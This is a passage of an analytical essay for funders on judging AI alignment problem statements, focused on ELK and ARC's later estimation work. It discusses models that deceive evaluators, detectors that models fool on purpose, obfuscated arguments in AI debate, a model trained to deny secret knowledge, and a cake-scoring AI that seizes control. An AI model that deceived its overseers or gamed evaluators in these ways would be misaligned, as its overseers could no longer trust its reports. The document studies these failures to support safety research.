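In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022), Nate Soares, the first author of *Corrigibility*, argued that several research proposals neglect the hard part of alignment. He expects a "sharp left turn", when a system's abilities start to generalize to almost everything while its alignment doesn't.

Soares had two complaints about ELK. First, the new abilities might not come from gradient descent, just as most human technology came from culture rather than genes, in which case developers couldn't train a reporter alongside them. Second, the reporter might quickly become unable to interpret the system's concepts. A reporter that could still interpret them would be decoding an alien mind, which would itself take a great deal of capability.

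Christiano replied that ARC had already considered several ways for abilities to arise outside training. A model might search for good policies internally, patterns of thought might compete inside it, or it might reason about how to think better. He thought each could cause trouble but none was clearly fatal. He asked Soares to describe a particular computation on which ELK would fail, and found the objection too vague to use without such an example.

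This reply doesn't fully answer the objection. ELK's formal statement tests the model that comes out of training, so a system that kept learning after its release could satisfy the statement at first and become dishonest later. Christiano's main hope for such cases was that an aligned model would try to stay aligned. This might be true, but a solver doesn't have to show it to satisfy the statement.

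John Wentworth, whose pointers problem resembles ontology identification, made the objection closest to Strawson's. He thought Christiano was assuming that finding a faithful concrete version of the problem isn't the hard part. If it is, people who work only on versions they can already state will never reach it. He would rather look for the pattern behind many failures, even before anyone can formalise it. Christiano answered that by "concrete" he meant giving examples of the difficulty and of particular approaches that fail because of it, not formalising it. He said nobody had yet produced such examples for the sharp left turn.

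Both of them were willing to work from examples, but they disagreed about whether to act on a worry before anyone has an example of it. The ELK statement can't settle that disagreement. A funder could reasonably pay for both kinds of work, but problem statements come from Christiano's kind.

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, objected to the worst-case standard in a comment on Abram Demski's *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* (2022). He thinks allowing improbable counterexamples leads researchers to assume one speculative danger after another, until they are exploring only a tiny, contorted set of solutions. Suppose developers reward an agent for approaching diamonds. The breaker points out that the agent might learn to care about the reward process instead, so the builder designs an elaborate scheme to prevent this. Turner would first ask which training conditions produce that outcome.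 He suspects a network trained mainly by prediction and imitation wouldn't model its own training in enough detail for that to happen.

Demski replied that the builder is allowed to say this and can test it. He doubted that tests on today's networks would be much evidence about far more capable ones, because a large enough network probably contains the bad pattern from the start, and training has to select against it. Turner agreed that his main point was about experiments. This suggests that his complaint is mostly about how people play the game, but it still matters to funders because they fund the game as people play it.

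Turner also criticises the plan for using ELK to solve the rest of alignment. Christiano and colleagues hope to use ELK to build a reward signal that they would be happy for an AI to maximise. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022), Turner argues that nobody needs such a signal, because a loss function shapes what a network learns and doesn't have to express what people want. He thinks finding an objective safe enough to maximise is harder than the whole alignment problem. If he is right, a solution to ELK could still be useful for checking what an AI is doing, but using it to build such a reward signal would make alignment harder than it needs to be.

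### How ARC narrowed its own problem

ARC has since changed its research question several times, and each change had a reason.

The narrowing began inside the 2021 report, which concentrates on ontology identification and leaves models that learn or plan internally to an appendix. The report expresses unease about this choice and scepticism of research that assumes one of these difficulties is solved in order to study the other, because the real problem could fall between the two.

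In late 2022 ARC turned to mechanistic anomaly detection. In the vault example, the predictor normally forecasts a picture of a diamond because a real diamond is reflecting light into a working camera. If a thief replaces the diamond with a fake, the predictor forecasts the same picture for a different reason. A detector that could explain the normal forecasts would flag this one as unusual, without translating anything into English.

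This version kept the vault, the predictor and the tampering that no person could notice. It dropped the reporter, and with it the need to match the model's concepts to human ones. That removes a lot of work, but everything now depends on what a "reason" is, which ARC couldn't define in 2021 either.

David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left very sceptical of its agenda, found another gap. The vault's AI might hire guards or build a second AI to protect the diamond. The explanation for the diamond's safety would then be that the guards were pursuing their assigned goal, and this explanation would hold whether or not they pursued it honestly. An ARC researcher agreed in 2026 that the agenda doesn't guarantee the alignment of further systems that an AI builds. It aims to show how to align systems of the current kind, though readers of the 2021 report could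 easily have expected more.

Matolcsi also asked which facts an explanation may leave unexplained. Nobody can derive from first principles that "Obama" often follows "Barack", so some regularities have to be taken as given. But if "this model behaves well when asked" can also be taken as given, the explanation could miss deception. In 2026 the ARC researcher answered that ARC now expects to explain everything a network computes and to take only facts about its training data as given. Unusually for a revision, this makes the problem harder, and ARC can no longer excuse a failure to explain part of the computation by calling it a brute regularity.

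ARC also worked on low-probability estimation, which means estimating how often a model does something too rare to find by sampling. Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton's *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) tested methods for this on small language models, where the rare event was the model choosing one particular next word. One family of methods changed the inputs to make that word more common and then corrected for the change. The other fitted a curve to the model's internal scores and extrapolated to the rare end. Both beat simple sampling, and changing the inputs worked better than extrapolating.

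These experiments kept the worry about behaviour that testers never see. They dropped the whole difficulty of the vault problem, which was telling whether something that looks fine really is, because a computer can check at once whether the model chose the word.

The 2025 matching sampling principle continues in this direction. In *Competing with sampling*, ARC leaves the risk that a smart model could fool the catastrophe detector "mostly out of scope". This is the same problem as the fooled camera.

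A footnote describes a three-step way to get from the narrower problem back to the original one. Developers first build a detector *C* so robust that the model can fool it only on purpose. They then explain why *C* normally reports no catastrophe during training, and use the explanation to build a second detector, *A*, which returns 1 whenever *C* reports no catastrophe for an unusual reason. Finally, they train the model to reduce the average of max{*C*, *A*}, so a model that fools *C* would still get a bad score because it would set off *A*.

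ARC's first solved cases are further from ELK's vault example. They include untrained networks with random weights, which have no learned knowledge to elicit. These networks don't need an explanation, because in ARC's formulation the random weights belong to the context and the explanation string is empty. Solving these cases is sensible preparation, but they share with ELK only the hope of learning about a network from its structure.

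By 2026 the way back looked less certain. ARC's overview from that year lists five ingredients of its plan, and a reporter that answers questions is not among them. Anomaly detection, the footnote's second step, is on the list, but it is marked as optional and "mostly on the back burner". Nobody has turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. According to the overview, probably no one at ARC can spell out how it would work, though many there remain optimistic.

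The plan still needs a function that scores outputs, or states of the world, as good or bad. That function would have to distinguish a staged scene from a real one, which is ELK's original difficulty. Someone who funds ARC's current work is paying for mathematics about estimating what networks do. That mathematics may be valuable, but by ARC's own account, the part that connects it to the vault doesn't exist yet.

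### How experimenters narrowed it

Experimenters instead looked for knowledge inside language models. EleutherAI, a research group that took up ELK, describes the problem as the lack of a sure way to understand what models believe. It points out that a language model learns to continue text, and people often write things that are false, so the most likely continuation isn't always true. This broadens the subject from ELK's off-camera events to a model's beliefs in general, which researchers could study straight away.

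Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find a model's beliefs without using any correct answers. Their method, contrast-consistent search, writes out each yes-or-no question twice, once answered "yes" and once answered "no". It records the network's internal activity for each version and trains a probe, a small classifier that turns this activity into a probability that the statement is true. The probe gets a good score if its two probabilities add up to 1 and one of them is close to 0. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the probe was on average four percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers. It also stayed accurate when the researchers prompted the models to answer wrongly.

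The hope was that truth is one of very few things in a network that behave this consistently. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) showed that a probe can get a perfect score by tracking any property of a question, such as whether it contains the word "banana". If the property holds, the probe gives 1 to the "yes" version and 0 to the "no" version, and if it doesn't, the probe does the reverse. The two numbers always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the score is perfect even though the probe has learned nothing about truth.

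This also happened in practice. When the researchers added one of two random words to each prompt, the probe often learned to tell the words apart. When they added the opinion of a character called Alice, it learned to report what Alice thought. This second probe is a human simulator in a real language model. The result also fits the 2021 report, in which Christiano and colleagues guess that a dishonest reporter can always find some way to pass a consistency check.

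Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) went back to labelled data in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*. Across twelve sets of questions, they trained models to make systematic mistakes whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, then trained probes to recover the right answer. They measured how reliably each probe ranked true statements above false ones. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between the truthful and untruthful settings, and 75% when the test questions were harder than the ones it had trained on. An anomaly detector also picked out the untruthful behaviour with a score of 0.95, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

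This experiment keeps more of ELK than contrast-consistent search does, because it tests the strategy that the 2021 report begins with, which is to train on easy questions and hope that honesty carries over to hard ones. The results are encouraging. But the researchers could answer the hard questions themselves, and the models probably worked them out with concepts that people share, whereas the breaker's worst case is a model that thinks in a way no person does.

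The closest copy of the vault is in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023), which has four collections of text examples, one involving diamonds. Each example comes with several measurements that are supposed to show whether something good happened, and a model learns to predict them. In some examples all the measurements are positive because the good thing happened, and in others because something tampered with them. A method has to tell these apart without any labels for the tampered cases. Some methods beat simple ones on most of the collections, but none reached the best possible score.

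*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) tests ways to extract a secret from a model. The researchers trained three families of models to use a piece of knowledge while denying that they had it. One family answered questions as if the user were female but wouldn't admit to knowing the user's sex. Another AI then tried to guess the secret using various tools. One of the most effective was writing the first few words of the model's reply and letting the model finish the sentence.

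That trick works because the model can already put the secret into words, and its training only stops it from doing so. A predictor that tracks a diamond through its own concepts has no ready-made description in words for the trick to draw out. These experiments are useful for auditing chatbots, but they mostly replace the problem of translating a model's concepts into words with the problem of getting a model to say what it already can.

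*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) returned to something like ELK's reporter by training a language model to answer questions in English about another model's internal activity. The oracles recovered facts that researchers had trained into a model but that appeared nowhere in the text it was reading. They matched or beat earlier methods on three of four comparison tasks. But like the first strategy in the 2021 report, they learn from questions whose answers someone already knows, so the breaker's old objection still applies.

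### Questions to ask about a cut

The history of ELK suggests some questions that a judge can put to anyone who proposes a smaller problem.

- Is there a written route back to the broad problem, and can its author describe every step? The 2021 report has a route with several doubtful steps. The one for matching sampling fits into a footnote, and ARC can't yet describe its central step.
- Does anything on the list of exclusions come back later as an assumption? Human values and counterfactuals both did in ELK's argument that narrow questions are enough. An author who finds this should say so beside the exclusion.
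- Is the hard case still in the smaller problem? In the vault, the hard case is an event that no person could detect. Any experiment that scores methods against known answers has to use a stand-in for this, and its authors should explain why the stand-in is a good one.
- What would failure show? If no method works when the predictor is a simple Bayes net, ELK has no worst-case solution, so a failure on the small problem says something about the large one. Success often says much less. An estimator that works on random networks may not work on trained ones.
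- Is somebody working on what the author dropped? ARC's overview calls its own question of what to align AI to the most neglected part of the agenda, and says that few people know enough about both ARC's methods and the wider field to work on it.
- What would make the author restore the missing part? "When we have a working estimator" is a usable answer. If the author can't name any such point, the smaller problem has probably become the subject.

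## Judging whether the problem can be worked on

A smaller problem can keep everything that mattered about the larger one and still be a poor use of money, because nobody can get anywhere with it. Nobody can be sure in advance that a problem is tractable, but a judge can look for some early signs:

- Readers of the statement can produce a first attempt in hours or days.
- Somebody can refute a bad attempt quickly, and its author accepts the refutation.
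- Each refutation shows what a better attempt would need.
- Easier versions of the problem fall before the full one does.

The ELK prize contest showed that people could propose solutions to the problem and refute them. Christiano and colleagues also claimed that they could test many training strategies on paper in the time it would take to build and test one.

It's harder to tell whether the refutations taught anyone much. One useful refutation concerned the idea that penalising slow reporters should favour honesty. A human simulator has to work through the person's whole model of the world to answer even one question, while the direct translator can look up the answer in work the predictor has already done. The breaker replied that the person's model may be quick to work through. If the training questions are easy, the human simulator takes the same time however large the predictor gets,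 while the direct translator has more and more to search. Very hard questions don't necessarily help either. A question that depends on reading an encrypted message, for instance, could stump both reporters equally.

From this counterexample, the builder learns to look for training questions that the human simulator answers slowly and that a reporter reusing the predictor's work answers quickly. The builder would not have learned this if the breaker had only said that the AI might be deceptive. Christiano and colleagues found this counterexample much more hopeful than the earlier ones, but left the search for such questions open.

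ELK's weakest point was its easier versions. Christiano and colleagues thought several of their techniques could handle the simplest version of the human simulator, but every technique failed once the breaker adjusted the bad reporter, which left no solved case to build on.

### ARC's forecasts

The ELK report's authors did something that funders should ask of more applicants, and wrote down what they expected:

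- They hoped to make significant progress by the end of 2022, which could mean getting closer to a solution or understanding better what makes the problem difficult.
- Christiano gave perhaps a 25% chance to major progress within a year that would qualitatively change their picture.
- He gave perhaps a 50% chance that it's possible to solve ELK in the worst case.

During 2022, ARC ran its prize contest, turned to mechanistic anomaly detection, and released *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, by Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) credit that paper with raising the question of whether there is a general way to estimate quantities by deduction, and they took their main technique from it. Although it influenced this later work, the 2022 paper is about estimation,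 not vaults or reporters.

Nobody can score the 50% forecast yet, because nobody has solved ELK in the worst case or proved that it's impossible.

The 25% forecast had a deadline, but its score depends on what counts as "major" progress. A common scoring method squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0, so lower is better. Christiano scores 0.56 if ARC's change of direction counts as major progress and 0.06 if it doesn't.

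The ELK report suggests a stricter reading. It says that a counterexample that cleanly captured some fundamental difficulty in ELK would itself be major progress. ARC doesn't appear to have published one in 2022, or a training strategy that survived every counterexample. On that reading the answer is no and 25% looks like a sensible forecast, though a single forecast is weak evidence of whether somebody forecasts well.

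The hope for "significant progress" is the least useful of the three, because almost any year of honest work brings people closer to a solution or to understanding why there isn't one. ARC also predicted that if it eventually got stuck, it would be in a state that looked very different. That was arguably right, though mostly because ARC changed the problem.

A funder can ask applicants to forecast what they will publish and by what date, and to name who will judge the result. An applicant might write, "By 31 December we will publish a training strategy for the Bayes net case that three named outsiders fail to break in a week." An applicant who can't write such a sentence may still be worth funding, but the funder will have trouble knowing when to stop funding the work.

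### Arguments that ELK has no solution

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a result that seems to make the problem unsolvable. They describe the AI's world with a causal influence diagram, a set of variables joined by arrows, including the AI's decisions and its training score. In their main example, an AI answers questions about the weather using reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. Nobody has measured the sunshine. The AI might be able to infer it from the other measurements, but the developers can't directly check an answer about sunshine, so the training score can't depend on how sunny it was.

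One paper calls an answer truthful if it's correct, and honest if it's the one the AI considers most probable given what it believes. An AI with limited knowledge can always be honest but can't always be truthful. The paper proves that in suitable environments the two are equivalent for an AI that is capable enough and has enough information. One might therefore reward correct answers and hope that honesty follows.

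Now suppose that developers train an AI to say whether pieces of code are correct, using an engineer's verdicts as feedback. The AI might learn to predict whether the code is correct, or it might learn to predict what the engineer will say. If the engineer judges every training example correctly, nobody can tell from the AI's behaviour which of these it has learned. The difference appears only when the code contains a bug too subtle for the engineer. Friedl and colleagues call an AI that predicts the verdict an evaluation simulator, which is a more general version of ELK's human simulator. They prove two things about it:

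- If the evaluator makes mistakes during training, and the mistakes follow a pattern that an AI can learn, then every AI that does as well as possible on the training score is an evaluation simulator.
- If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, then a training strategy that is indifferent between equally capable AIs may produce an evaluation simulator.

The second result is the impossibility theorem, which is much narrower than the paper's title suggests. It covers only training strategies that don't favour any of several equally good AIs over the others, and every penalty in the ELK report is an attempt to make training favour some over others. Christiano and colleagues had already written in 2021 that it seemed necessary to use information beyond behaviour, since many reporters would get a good score and some of them would behave badly later. The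 theorem also shows only that training may go wrong, which rules out a guarantee of honesty but leaves open how often that would happen.

Friedl and colleagues also assume that the AI and the people share one set of variables, which removes ontology identification, the part ARC called the core difficulty. They acknowledge this and ask what it would mean to answer honestly about a variable that has no counterpart in the AI's model of the world. The assumption gives them a precise definition of honesty, which an impossibility proof needs and the ELK report lacked. It also means a solution to their version might not solve ARC's.

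The theorem still gives funders a good reason to turn down any ELK proposal that consists only of more careful marking, unless the applicant can explain why training would favour the honest AI over one that imitates the marker.

Another argument counts against methods that examine a network only after training. Most cryptographers believe it's possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that nobody with a realistic amount of computing power could learn anything from the code beyond its inputs and outputs. If a model's weights were scrambled this way, examining them would be hopeless. The Alignment Research Center plans to get around this by recording each piece of structure as it forms during training. ELK's formal statement allows this, since the solver may change the training procedure. But the argument does undermine the simpler plan of training models exactly as companies do now and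 questioning them afterwards, at least if the method has to work in the worst case.

### A more specific goal

The blog post *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* describes two weeks at ARC by a visitor with a background in statistical physics. ELK had made sense to the visitor philosophically, but they had trouble turning it into experiments on current models. Other researchers have run ELK experiments, mostly by changing the problem. The visitor found the matching sampling work much easier to get into. ARC gave them small projects that suited a physicist, and they describe the daily work as arguing about combinatorics at a whiteboard. One friendly visitor isn't much evidence, but a newcomer being useful within two weeks is a good sign that the problem can be worked on.

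In 2025, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) wrote that its theoretical progress that year was the fastest they had seen since 2022, and credited most of it to the goal of beating random sampling. Before adopting that goal, ARC had wanted to estimate mathematical quantities by reasoning but "had no particular benchmark" for deciding whether a method was good enough. The post also advertises jobs, so it's fair to discount it a little, but the results that followed are public and other people can check them.

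ARC began with a geometry problem. Given k random arrows pointing out from the centre of a ball in n dimensions, the task is to find the probability that a random point on the surface lies within 90 degrees of all of them. If the arrows were all perpendicular to each other, the probability would be exactly 1/2ᵏ. Random arrows are only roughly perpendicular, so the algorithm has to calculate a correction from the particular arrows it is given.

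The sampling method tests 1/ε² random points and counts how many are on the right side of every arrow. ARC's algorithm takes one arrow at a time and keeps a polynomial that approximates whether a point is on the right side of every arrow so far. More computation allows a more detailed polynomial, whose degree is the largest d for which nᵈ is at most 1/ε², where n is the number of dimensions. With 100 dimensions and a budget equal to a million samples, d is 3. At the end, the algorithm calculates the polynomial's average exactly, without testing any points. ARC says this competes with sampling in theory and in practice, and that it has adapted the method to estimate how often random logical formulas are true. ARC doesn't have a solution for arrows that a learning algorithm has chosen.

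### Random networks, with numbers

The next problem was to estimate the average output of a neural network with random weights. In 2025, ARC believed it had an algorithm and a proof sketch, and hoped to publish within months. Wu and colleagues published the full proof and experiments in 2026, so this is one prediction that ARC clearly met.

The method starts from the known distribution of the inputs, which are independent and follow a bell curve, and doesn't run any inputs through the network. It calculates the means, variances and covariances of the numbers in the first layer, uses those to calculate the same statistics for the next layer, and continues until it reaches the output. These statistics are the simplest cumulants, quantities that summarise a distribution. Higher-order cumulants measure how far a distribution departs from a bell curve. Tracking more of them takes longer but makes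 the estimate more accurate if the network is wide enough.

The straightforward version of this method fails because its rough formula causes a lasting error when a neuron is paired with itself. Two different neurons in a wide network usually have a very small covariance, so the formula does little harm there. But a neuron's covariance with itself is its variance, which doesn't shrink as the network gets wider. The error analysis led Wu and colleagues to handle these repeated terms separately and, in some versions, to track one extra number. When they removed both changes as a test, the error no longer fell as the network got wider.

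They checked their estimates by running about 17 billion random inputs through each network. The table compares the best versions of the algorithm with sampling that used the same amount of arithmetic, on networks with 256 neurons per layer.

| Hidden layers | Squared error compared with sampling |
|---|---|
| 2 | About 1,000 times smaller |
| 4 | About 10 to 100 times smaller |
| 8 | Larger, once the algorithm tracks fourth-order cumulants |

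They also proved that, for any fixed number of layers and a high enough required accuracy, sampling takes longer than their algorithm by a factor proportional to the network's width. The proof covers networks whose neurons apply polynomial functions, but the experiments mostly used a more common function.

They also tested rare events, which are the reason ARC cares about this problem. They made the network output 1 only when its last internal value passed a threshold. Using about as much arithmetic as 5,695 samples, their algorithm kept its typical relative error under 30% for events with a chance of around one in 570,000. It beat the alternatives until the chance fell to roughly one in 50 million. With the same amount of arithmetic, sampling does worse than always guessing zero once an event is rarer than one in 5,695. The rare-event test is more relevant than the error bound in the formal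 principle, which an estimator can meet by always answering zero.

Wu and colleagues counted arithmetic operations rather than running time, and their current code spends most of its time on steps that barely affect the count. They expect better programming to fix this. They don't know whether the method can match sampling on very deep or very narrow random networks. Training a small network to imitate another using their estimates worked, but it was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, possibly because their guarantees apply only to random networks.

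### Where the easy cases stop

Trained networks are the ones that matter for safety, and progress on them is much slower. ARC's first serious attempt used what it calls a narrow setting, a network with one very wide hidden layer in which only the second layer of weights is trained. The method for random networks doesn't work here because it ignores higher-order cumulants, and training can produce weights that make those cumulants the largest. ARC plans to have the explanation supply tables of numbers describing the function that the network computes, then add up an infinite series built from them. In 2025 ARC could do the sum by brute force if the hidden layer was enormous compared with the input, but it was still looking for a faster way to handle hidden layers that were merely large.

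Matching sampling shows better early signs than ELK. Researchers have solved easier versions of it and learned why other methods failed. But the solved versions involve random objects, which have no learned structure to explain. ARC's overview acknowledges that ARC doesn't have "a single non-trivial problem" about finding and using structure that it fully understands. It adds that continued failure to find good small examples would be a huge red flag. That is useful for an applicant to say, because a funder could later judge ARC's progress by it.

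The overview also claims that the estimation work is easy to divide up, with one academic taking transformers, the kind of network behind most chatbots, and another taking a problem from physics. Work on real-world inputs isn't ready to be divided this way because it still requires too much background knowledge.

In 2025, David Matolcsi, the former ARC researcher, raised deeper doubts about the agenda. Mathematicians have long used informal arguments to guess at truths, but nobody has created a formal language for those arguments, and he thought ARC's attempts hadn't got very far. He also worried about how a program that searches for explanations would decide what to explain. Suppose a model knows that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity causes both. A program looking for the best explanation might rediscover Newton's theory, use more computation than it took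 to train the model, and run out of computation before it reached anything dangerous. He said people at ARC usually gave their ambitious plans a 10–20% chance of success, much higher than his own estimate.

An ARC researcher replied in 2026 that the program no longer needs to make this choice. The explanation describes the model's overall structure, and the estimator handles the remaining details by spending more computation on each question it is asked. The researcher called the new answers bolder and easier to prove wrong. For example, ARC should be able to estimate how much losing its queen lowers a chess program's chances of winning, more accurately than by playing practice games with the same effort. This makes the plan easier to judge, but nobody has yet shown that it works.

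### Obfuscated arguments in debate

A clear account of why a method fails can also be a good problem statement. In AI safety by debate, two AI systems argue and a person judges. In one version, a debater can defend a hard claim by splitting it into smaller ones, and the opponent picks one to challenge. They repeat this until the remaining claim is simple enough for the person to check.

In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described how a dishonest debater could win. The debater splits a false claim into, say, a hundred steps that all look fine. The opponent can tell that there's a mistake somewhere but can't find it. The judge can't rely on this objection, because a dishonest opponent could say the same thing about a sound argument with a hundred steps. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it had come up in debate experiments as well as in theory.

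The obfuscated arguments problem describes a specific way of cheating in debate, so researchers could check any new set of rules against it, though someone could also reasonably have taken it as a reason to give up on debate. Some later work avoided the problem by no longer splitting claims. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) keeps the splitting, which makes debate efficient, and changes what the opponent has to do. A prover, Alice, splits the problem into smaller claims, and an estimator, Bob, only has to say how probable each one is. Alice then chooses a claim to debate further and says whether Bob's number is too high or too low.

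Bob no longer has to find the mistake. If he gives each of the hundred steps a 99% chance of being right and treats them as independent, the chance that they are all right is only about 37%, so the argument isn't persuasive. To win, Alice has to pick a step and show that it deserves more than 99%.

This also makes the task harder for an honest Alice. If her steps deserve 99.9% each, her argument has about a 90% chance of being sound, but she has to convince the judge that each step deserves 99.9% and not 99%. The method therefore relies on a condition called stability, roughly that tiny changes in the probabilities don't change the conclusion. Without stability, an honest Bob can still defeat any incorrect argument, so the method stays safe, but it may fail to establish things that are true. The method is claimed to mitigate this problem, not to solve it.

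This partial answer came about five years after the problem was described, which is longer than most grants last. It also doesn't solve ELK, because Christiano and colleagues had already assumed that methods like debate work and still found counterexamples.

### AI systems as solvers

AI systems have solved open mathematical problems, including some of the Erdős problems, and OpenAI has announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations. Some problems that would take people too long may therefore become tractable, provided that someone can check the answers. The clearest successes are in mathematics, where proof checkers exist. It's uncertain how far these successes carry over to alignment theory, and that depends a lot on the form of the problem.

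The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) estimation problems are probably the best suited. The random network problem specifies how to choose the weights and inputs, how to measure the error, and how much computation is allowed, so a program can score an answer. ARC has launched a public contest to improve its algorithms for random networks. But a score can't show whether an estimator is "mechanistic". Wu and colleagues also tested quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which spreads the test inputs more evenly than random choice does, and it beat ordinary sampling by a factor of up to ten. An AI system told only to beat sampling could submit this method, and ARC would learn nothing about how networks work.

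The conjecture about reversible circuits is also suitable, though perhaps more for attempts to break it than to prove it. An AI system could spend a week looking for a trivial way to satisfy the conjecture, and ARC would benefit whether or not the system found one.

ELK is much less suitable. An AI system could write thousands of training strategies overnight, and perhaps thousands of counterexamples, but somebody would still have to decide which cases are plausible and whether the model really "knew" better. ARC already found this hard with the 197 proposals in its contest, and thousands more might take more time to read than they were worth.

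This suggests that capable AI systems make a good problem statement more valuable mainly when checking an answer is much easier than finding one. They also make a bad one more harmful, because a machine may solve the wrong problem before anybody notices, and people may mistake the solution for progress on safety.

Before paying for a year of work on a problem, a funder can cheaply test whether it is tractable by giving the statement to a strong AI system for a day and asking several reviewers to mark its attempts. If the system succeeds, the problem was either easy or badly stated. If it fails but the reviewers agree about where each attempt goes wrong, the problem may be worth a year of somebody's time. If the reviewers can't agree on whether an attempt succeeded, the author should revise the statement before anyone starts work.

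## Judging importance, and what funders have written

A problem statement can capture the original worry and allow steady progress but still matter little, because safe AI may not depend on solving the problem. Nobody can measure a problem's importance in advance, so its supporters have to argue for it. They usually claim that a solution would allow something valuable, that every route to safe advanced AI runs into the problem, or that researchers would learn something useful even by failing.

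Almost any problem can look important if you start from it and imagine what solving it might lead to. A commenter on the forum post *Plausible cases for HRAD work* suggests working backwards from the smallest body of research that would be enough to build advanced AI safely, and asking which questions most probably belong to it. Among those, the commenter prefers questions that researchers can already state and start working on, that would help answer the others, and that are less likely to speed up the arrival of advanced AI.

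### ELK's case in four premises

Christiano and colleagues call worst-case ELK one of the most exciting open problems in alignment theory, and perhaps the most exciting. Their argument comes down to four premises:

1. People would be in very bad shape if AI systems made many important decisions while keeping basic facts about the consequences to themselves.
2. Everyone who is optimistic about alignment assumes either that ELK will turn out to be easy or that people can avoid it.
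3. A worst-case solution would fit into a larger plan for aligning AI.
4. Work on the worst case helps even if nobody finds a solution.

Hardly anyone would dispute the first. The ELK report describes a scenario in which AI systems build a complicated factory in Tanzania and people can't tell whether it makes tiny drones designed to kill them. Its authors had not met anyone who would be content to keep trusting such systems indefinitely.

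The second premise describes two hopes. One is that training a model on questions people can answer will make it honest about harder ones, or that some other practical method will work. The other is that developers can limit themselves to training weaker systems, using methods such as debate that break a task into pieces people understand, and that these systems will then help find a more permanent solution.

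The evidence for this premise is a set of conversations, and the two hopes cover nearly every way things could go well, since any alignment problem that doesn't stop you was either easy or avoidable. The premise therefore only becomes informative once a funder puts odds on the two hopes. If a funder gives a 50% chance that ELK is easy and a 30% chance that it's hard but avoidable, a worst-case solution would be decisive in the remaining 20% of cases. With odds of 80% and 15%, only 5% of cases remain, and the same solution is worth about a quarter as much.

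The experiments since 2021 haven't done much to settle those odds, since even the encouraging ones used models that probably think in human concepts.

The premise can also be tested on AI control, a plan that the ELK report doesn't discuss. UK AISI funds research on control, which tries to prevent catastrophes by restricting what a system can do and using other models to oversee it. This would avoid ELK for as long as the overseers can recognise a dangerous action. Once a system can take dangerous actions that look harmless to every overseer, somebody has to find out what it knows, which is the problem ELK describes. So control seems to postpone the problem, which is very useful if the delay is long enough.

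Christiano and colleagues want a worst-case solution so that we don't have to rely on either hope. They think such a solution matters most if AI progress is fast or people respond to it without coordinating.

### The larger plan

To explain how ELK fits into a full solution, Christiano and colleagues tell a deliberately silly story about an AI called Cakey. Suppose the most efficient way to train a very intelligent AI is to have it bake cakes and score each one from 1 to 10. Once Cakey is clever enough, it takes over the world and forces people to give all its cakes a 10. The authors hope to get Cakey's skills without training an AI that wants high scores, in four steps:

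1. Search for instructions that would let people, with help from AI, bake cakes as good as Cakey's.
2. Deal with the fact that the best instructions may be incomprehensible, such as "run this physics simulation". A solution to ELK would connect the simulation to things people care about, such as whether anyone has died.
3. Have people use that connection to score possible futures, roughly by the method of deferring to their future selves.
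4. Train a new AI on those scores.

They expect problems with every step and believe the second contains much of the difficulty. But solving the second step is worth much less if the others fail, and the ELK report doesn't estimate how likely the others are to work. If each of the other three independently has a 70% chance of working, the chance that all three work is about 34%. At 90% each, it is about 73%.

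Even a perfect version of this plan could end badly, because the new AI might behave well during training and seek power afterwards. Christiano and colleagues think the techniques that solve ELK would probably help here too, because in both cases training has to favour an honest model over a dishonest one that gets the same score. That's a reasonable guess, but nobody can check it until somebody solves ELK and others can see what the solution relies on. A technique that works only for a question-answering component might not transfer to a whole agent. Alex Turner's objection to seeking a reward that is safe to maximise would rule out the fourth step.

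ELK's importance doesn't depend on the Cakey plan, though. An owner who could ask the vault's AI whether the diamond was still there, and believe the answer, would be safer whatever plan they were following. This argument is more modest than the one about outer alignment, the problem of finding a goal that is safe to give an AI, but it depends on far fewer assumptions. An author who has both kinds of argument should put the modest one first.

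### What failure would teach

The fourth premise is that trying helps, and the ELK report gives several reasons to believe it. Developers who know where the best strategies break down know what to measure. Theoretical work would also produce a list of strategies that developers could turn to quickly if existing methods started to fail, and it would show how far to trust debate and similar techniques. Finally, if people plan to hand alignment research over to AI systems, doing some of it first would show whether that plan is feasible and make the systems' research easier to supervise.

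The claim about measurement has held up best. The ELK report described and named the human simulator before Farquhar, Varma and colleagues found one in a real language model. The list of strategies is harder to credit, since each one has a counterexample. A strategy that fails in the worst case might still work on a real model, but it's unclear whether developers in a hurry would use it.

The argument about handing research over to AI systems has become more pressing because Anthropic's copies of Claude already do alignment research on problems that come with a score. A written record of failed attempts could help people supervise similar work on ELK. But if AI systems become good at conceptual research, they might reproduce a year of human work in an afternoon.

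Supporters of almost any research could say that failure would teach something. That claim is more useful if a funder asks what somebody would do differently after a failure. ARC would change direction if its conjecture about reversible circuits proved false, which is a good answer. "We would understand the problem better" is too vague, because no result could contradict it.

I think the four premises make a strong case that somebody should work on ELK. The case for insisting on a worst-case solution is weaker, because it depends on how likely both hopes are to fail, and the report doesn't estimate that.

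### From 5% to 50%

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* says that ontology identification could be 5% or 50% of the remaining difficulty, and a solution would be worth much more in the second case.

Suppose a funder would pay $20 million to remove all of ELK's remaining difficulty, and values partial progress in proportion to the share it removes. The funder is considering a $500,000 grant for work on ontology identification.

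| Ontology identification's share | Value of solving it | Chance of success needed to justify the grant |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1 million | 50% |
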